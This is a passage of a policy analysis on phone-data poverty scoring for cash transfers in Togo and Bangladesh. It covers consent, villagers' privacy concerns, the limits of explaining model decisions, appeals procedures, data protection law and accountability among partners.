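Applicants had less say. They registered by giving a voter ID and a phone number, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2021), a public register of economics experiments. Asking permission then would have been too late, because the researchers had already scored every active subscriber in the country, 5.83 million numbers in all. About 177,000 people registered successfully in the first rural round, and roughly 129,000 of them had a score, so about 98% of the scored numbers belonged to subscribers who had not registered.

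Scoring everyone in advance let the programme pay successful applicants immediately. A programme could instead ask for permission during registration and score only the people who agree, though this would delay payments somewhat.

In Bangladesh, mobile operators computed features for a list of phone numbers, so the project did not score people outside the listed households. Surveyed households agreed to the use of their answers and phone data to determine eligibility. But Aiken and colleagues say in one place that the list held only the numbers of surveyed households that had consented, out of about 5,000, and in another that it held every number from the listing of about 106,000 households. The second account is more consistent with the programme, which chose its 22,000 recipients from the full listing. The study describes consent only for the surveyed households, not for the other 101,000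 or so.

| Whose records | Togo | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Survey participants | Consented before the researchers linked their answers to their records | Consented to the use of their answers and phone data |
| Applicants or listed households | Already had scores when they applied | Unclear whether those outside the survey consented |
| Other subscribers | Scored without applying | Not scored |
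| People they called or texted | Appeared in the records under codes | Appeared in the records under codes |

The person who consents for a household may not own the phone whose data is used. Interviewers in Bangladesh collected the numbers of all adults in each home, and if there were several phones, the model used the most senior member's. A daughter-in-law could answer the door and give the number of someone who was out at work.

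Aiken and colleagues note in their Afghan study that asking for consent gives people more control but complicates the logistics. Consent also means little if people who refuse lose the money. In the Bangladesh evaluation, households that refused to let researchers match their phone data went to the end of the queue, along with those that had no phone. Malawi offers people who refuse a home visit, which is a better model.

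### What villagers in Togo feared and hoped

For *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, Zoe Kahn and colleagues interviewed 124 people in rural Togo between January 2021 and April 2023, and asked 32 of them about privacy. Fifteen of the 32 had received Novissi payments, 13 had registered without receiving any, and four had never registered. None had attended high school.

The researchers changed their method as they learned what people understood. In early phone interviews, some participants thought operators recorded what they said, and others were unsure how precisely a phone revealed their location. The team then made laminated picture cards showing mobile money, calls, texts and location. The cards helped people understand the records, but many still couldn't imagine a good or bad use for the records. In the final round, the researchers read out short stories about what a government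 might do with them.

The researchers first asked all 32 people what they would want to keep private, without mentioning phones. Money came up most often. Fourteen people spoke of shame, nine of jealousy and six of losing control over their own money. One woman had gone three days without food for her family and told only her brother-in-law. Another hid her profits from her husband because he would spend them on drink and beat her. Several people feared that envious neighbours would use witchcraft against them.

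Fifteen people then discussed phone records. Eleven worried mainly about people nearby seeing the records, and eleven mentioned losing control of their money. Most cared little about records of calls and locations unless these could reveal how well a business was doing. Letting a distant government see the records seemed safer than letting a spouse see them, because faraway officials could not gossip or become jealous and might send help. Four were pleased that the records existed because they could settle disputes over whether someone had sent money.

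Only one participant, a 60-year-old man, shared the specialists' fear of surveillance and spoke about it at any length, saying that someone with a phone "has nowhere to hide".

All 13 people who heard the stories approved of using phone data to give money to the poor and rejected using it to force poor people to work. That is weak evidence of support for phone scoring, because each story stated whether the government's aim was to help or to punish. Their objections are more informative. Ten questioned whether the data would be accurate, and one woman pointed out that money in a mobile account may belong to someone else.

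The interviews can't show how common any of these views are in Togo. Participants often assumed at first that the researchers were connected with Novissi, and a local development official helped to recruit them. Both may have made people reluctant to criticise the government. The findings still point to a practical problem, because Kahn and colleagues warn that a message on a shared phone can reveal who receives aid, and Novissi told people by text message when they did not qualify. Giving the data to a village elder might satisfy a specialist worried about distant power, but it would expose people to the neighbours they fear most.

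### Why a refusal is hard to explain

Novissi's model estimated consumption from 857 to 1,042 features, depending on the period. It used gradient boosting, and the researchers tried settings that allowed up to 100 trees, each sorting people into as many as 20 groups. An applicant's estimate could therefore be the sum of 100 corrections, most depending on several features.

Software can divide such an estimate among the features, but the result can mislead. Suppose a model estimates that a woman consumes $1.35 a day, and the programme accepts people below $1.25. The model would have estimated $1.15, but it adds 20 cents for people who both use mobile internet and make calls from the capital, and nothing for people who do only one of these.

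A common technique, called *Shapley values*, averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added:

- If mobile internet comes first, it adds 0 cents and the calls from the capital add 20.
- If the calls come first, they add 0 cents and mobile internet adds 20.

Each feature gets an average of 10 cents. Without mobile internet, her estimate would be $1.15 and she would qualify. But a letter saying "mobile internet added 10 cents" would suggest that her estimate without it would be $1.25, still too high to qualify.

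Even an accurate explanation of the calculation may not help a woman wrongly refused aid. The model may have processed her phone records correctly and still produced the wrong result for her, for example because her son borrowed her SIM card and made calls from the capital. She can still show an interviewer how she lives. An appeal should therefore examine her circumstances rather than the model's calculation, except where the records may belong to someone else.

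Applicants also need to know the eligibility rule, but published accounts of Novissi give different cut-offs. The AEA RCT Registry entry gives $1.29 a day, while another account gives $1.25. Someone with an estimate of $1.27 would qualify only under the higher cut-off.

In Bangladesh, the project had told people almost nothing about the phone method. When interviewers later asked them how they thought it worked, most of those in the published sample of answers said they had no idea. Answers about the community meetings were more varied and sometimes wrong, and one person thought the meeting had held a lottery.

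### The price of a simpler rule

A programme could use a rule that people can check for themselves. Aiken and colleagues tested one for Togo that ranked people by their spending on calls and texts, priced at 50 CFA francs a minute and 30 francs a text. A woman who called for 60 minutes and sent 20 texts would have spent 3,600 francs. If the limit were 3,000 francs, she could see why she did not qualify and compare the figure with her own record of top-ups.

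The spending rule is clearer than the full model, but it found only 32 of every 100 poor people in the rural programme, while the full model found 47. Putting farm workers first found 41. This approach is easier to explain than either phone method, and someone whose occupation is wrong in the register can ask for a correction.

The researchers warn that people may also learn to cheat the spending rule if a programme uses it repeatedly. The full model is harder to cheat, partly because nobody can tell what it rewards, but this also prevents honest applicants from challenging its decisions. The choice between the rule and the model matters less if the programme has a good appeals process, because it can then keep the more accurate ranking and correct individual mistakes by looking at how people live.

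### What wrong decisions have done elsewhere

The best-documented harms from automated welfare decisions come from systems that don't use phone records. These cases show what can happen after a wrong match or a misread payment, but they can't be used to estimate how often phone scores would cause the same harm.

In *Automated Neglect* (2023), Human Rights Watch investigated Takaful, a Jordanian cash programme that the World Bank helps fund. Its algorithm ranked families using 57 indicators, including water and electricity use, and the government did not publish their weights. Some families believed owning an old car, which they needed for work, had counted against them, but they had no way to check. The World Bank replied that it was committed to social protection for everyone and would release more information about the programme.

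The Indian state of Telangana used software called Samagra Vedika to link records from different government databases and assess whether people qualified for benefits. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that the system had wrongly matched a widow's husband, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner with a similar name, and she lost her subsidised food. The state cancelled more than 1.8 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, though not all because of the software. After India's Supreme Court ordered new checks, officials found that about 15,500 of the first 206,000 households they reviewed, or 7.5%, were eligible after all. Amnesty International spent more than a year trying to audit the system but could not get the access it needed. It wrote to Posidex, which supplied the matching software, but had received no reply when it published its findings in 2024.

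Serbia's Social Card registry, introduced in 2022, combines official data on people's income and property and alerts social workers to possible changes in eligibility. In *Trapped by Automation* (2023), Amnesty International described a Roma woman who lost her benefits after the system treated a donation for her daughter's funeral as income. The government said that social workers, not the registry, make the decisions. That defence depends on whether social workers have the time and authority to overrule an alert.

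Phone scoring could repeat each of these mistakes. An operator may give an old number to a new customer, whom the model then scores on the previous owner's calls. A relative's deposit in a mobile money account may look like income, as the woman in rural Togo pointed out.

Mistakes can also harm the wider community, beyond the families wrongly left out. Cameron and Shah (2014), in *Can Mistargeting Destroy Social Capital and Stimulate Crime?*, studied a large Indonesian cash programme that paid many ineligible households and missed many eligible ones. Where targeting was worse, crime rose and people took part less in community groups. The mistakes were not randomly assigned, so weak local government might explain part of both the poor targeting and the crime. Still, the finding is consistent with the worries about jealousy in Togo.

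### A procedure for correcting decisions

The steps below are a judgement based on these failures. No study has tested them together.

1. **Give notice before scoring.** Tell people in their own language, and aloud where many can't read, which records the programme wants, for which months, who will see them and when it will delete them. Offer another way to apply to anyone who refuses.
2. **Give a reason in plain words.** A refusal could read: "From the use of this SIM card between March and September, we estimated that you live on more than $1.25 a day. This estimate may be wrong. Call this free number by 30 June to ask for a check." On a shared phone, the first message should say only that there is news, and the applicant should enter a private code to hear the rest.
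3. **Open a second route.** People without phones, or without recent records, need to be able to apply in person and receive money without a mobile account. The programme should reserve places for them, since a phone score can't rank them.
4. **Let a person decide appeals.** The reviewer should ask about the household's living conditions, with a short scorecard for instance, and have the power to overturn the score. An outsider is better than a neighbour, given what villagers said about shame.
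5. **Set a deadline.** Novissi's rural payments lasted five months, so an answer after six would have been useless to an applicant in urgent need. Two weeks is a reasonable limit. If the office misses it, the programme should start paying until it decides.
6. **Audit the people it rejected.** Interviewers should visit a random sample, including people who never complained, and the programme should pay those it wrongly refused.

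The review itself may be the cheaper part. In the earlier example of 1,000 phone users in rural Togo, the score selects 290 people and leaves out 154 who are poor and 556 who are not. If half of the rejected poor and a fifth of the other rejected users appeal, there would be 188 appeals, costing about $750 at $4 each. If reviewers then accept 80% of the poor applicants and 15% of the rest, they add 79 people and raise recall from 47% to 68%.

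Paying those 79 people about $67 each, roughly five months of Novissi payments, would cost another $5,300 and raise the total paid out by 27%. A programme has to set that money aside before it sends the first payment, or its reviewers will have to turn away people they know to be poor.

An audit is still necessary because appeals come only from people who received the message, understood it and thought it worth replying. In the same example, 22% of those rejected are poor. A random sample of 400 of them would measure that share to within about 4 percentage points, and would also include people who had given up.

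Someone outside the programme should run the audit, because the people who built a system have a stake in its reputation, even though they know it well. The researchers who evaluated Novissi's phone scores had also developed them. Togo's digital minister, Cina Lawson, is the first author of the World Bank case study *Novissi Togo* (Lawson, Koudeka and colleagues, 2023).

### The law where programmes have used phone data

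*Scaling Up Social Assistance Where Data is Scarce* reviews emergency programmes in Togo, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo that used phone or location data. Malawi, Bangladesh and Kenya have since started their own. All six countries have adopted general data protection rules, some only after the first payments.

| Country | Main data protection law | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Togo | Law of October 2019 | From 2020 |
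| Kenya | Data Protection Act, 2019 | From 2025 |
| DR Congo | Digital Code, March 2023 | During the pandemic, and again in 2025 |
| Nigeria | Data Protection Act, June 2023, after a weaker regulation of 2019 | During the pandemic |
| Malawi | Data Protection Act, 2024 | 2025 |
| Bangladesh | Ordinance of November 2025 | 2023 to 2024 |

A law may be passed before anyone can enforce it. Togo had a law when Novissi began, but the authority meant to enforce it was not yet operating. In Bangladesh, an ordinance lapses unless parliament passes it, so a new programme there should first confirm which rules are in force.

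Kenya's act has the most useful rule for a rejected applicant. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Where the law allows such a decision, the organisation must tell the person in writing that it was automated, and the person can then ask for a new decision that isn't based solely on automation. Nigeria's act lets people ask for human intervention and contest the result. A West African regional act of 2010, which covers Togo and Nigeria, restricts decisions based only on automated profiling.

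These rights have limits. Organisations may argue that a decision was not "solely" automated because an official approved the list, but an official who signs off 50,000 names in an afternoon cannot have reviewed each one. The laws also allow exceptions, for example where a person has consented or another law authorises the decision.

Consent is not the only legal ground for using personal data. A ministry may be able to rely on a public duty, and international law allows governments to limit privacy in a crisis if the limits are necessary and proportionate. That could justify scoring people without their consent during a lockdown, but the argument is much weaker for a permanent programme, because officials have time to ask.

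Telecom law also generally requires operators to keep their customers' communications confidential. A regulator's permission, like the one the Bangladesh project obtained, protects the operator but doesn't mean that customers have consented.

European law offers aid applicants little. The EU's data protection regulation requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but GiveDirectly's *Recipient Data Privacy Policy* applies the European and British rules only to people who deal with the charity from the EU or the UK. For everyone else, the charity's general rules apply, and the laws of the country where it collects the data may add to or override them, so a farmer in Togo depends mainly on Togolese law.

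### Who answers for a mistake

The World Bank's *Prioritizing the Poorest and Most Vulnerable in West Africa* (2021) names Togo's digital economy ministry as the government's lead on Novissi. Its partners included the University of California, Berkeley, Northwestern University, Innovations for Poverty Action and GiveDirectly. Two mobile operators supplied the records, which the researchers kept on university servers, and no single organisation could see every part of a decision.

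| What went wrong | Who can find it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The number belonged to someone else in the months scored | Operator | Operator and researchers |
| The model overestimated what the applicant consumes | A reviewer who visits the home | Ministry |
| The programme applied the wrong cut-off | Researchers or ministry | Ministry |
| The money went to the wrong account | Operator or GiveDirectly | Operator or GiveDirectly |

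Data protection laws usually place the main responsibility on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Several organisations can share that role. In a project like Novissi, the ministry sets the purpose and the researchers make many of the choices about method, so both could be controllers. A mobile operator is normally also a controller of its own customer records. A court might take years to divide responsibility among them, which is too long for a family that needs food.

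The partners' data-sharing agreement should make the ministry responsible for every eligibility decision, because the ministry has the public authority to make one. The ministry should also run a single free hotline for all complaints. The agreement should require the operators and researchers to answer the ministry's questions within a few days, and to keep the records needed for an appeal until the deadline for appeals has passed. It should also say which partner pays the missed instalments when an appeal succeeds after the programme's budget has run out.
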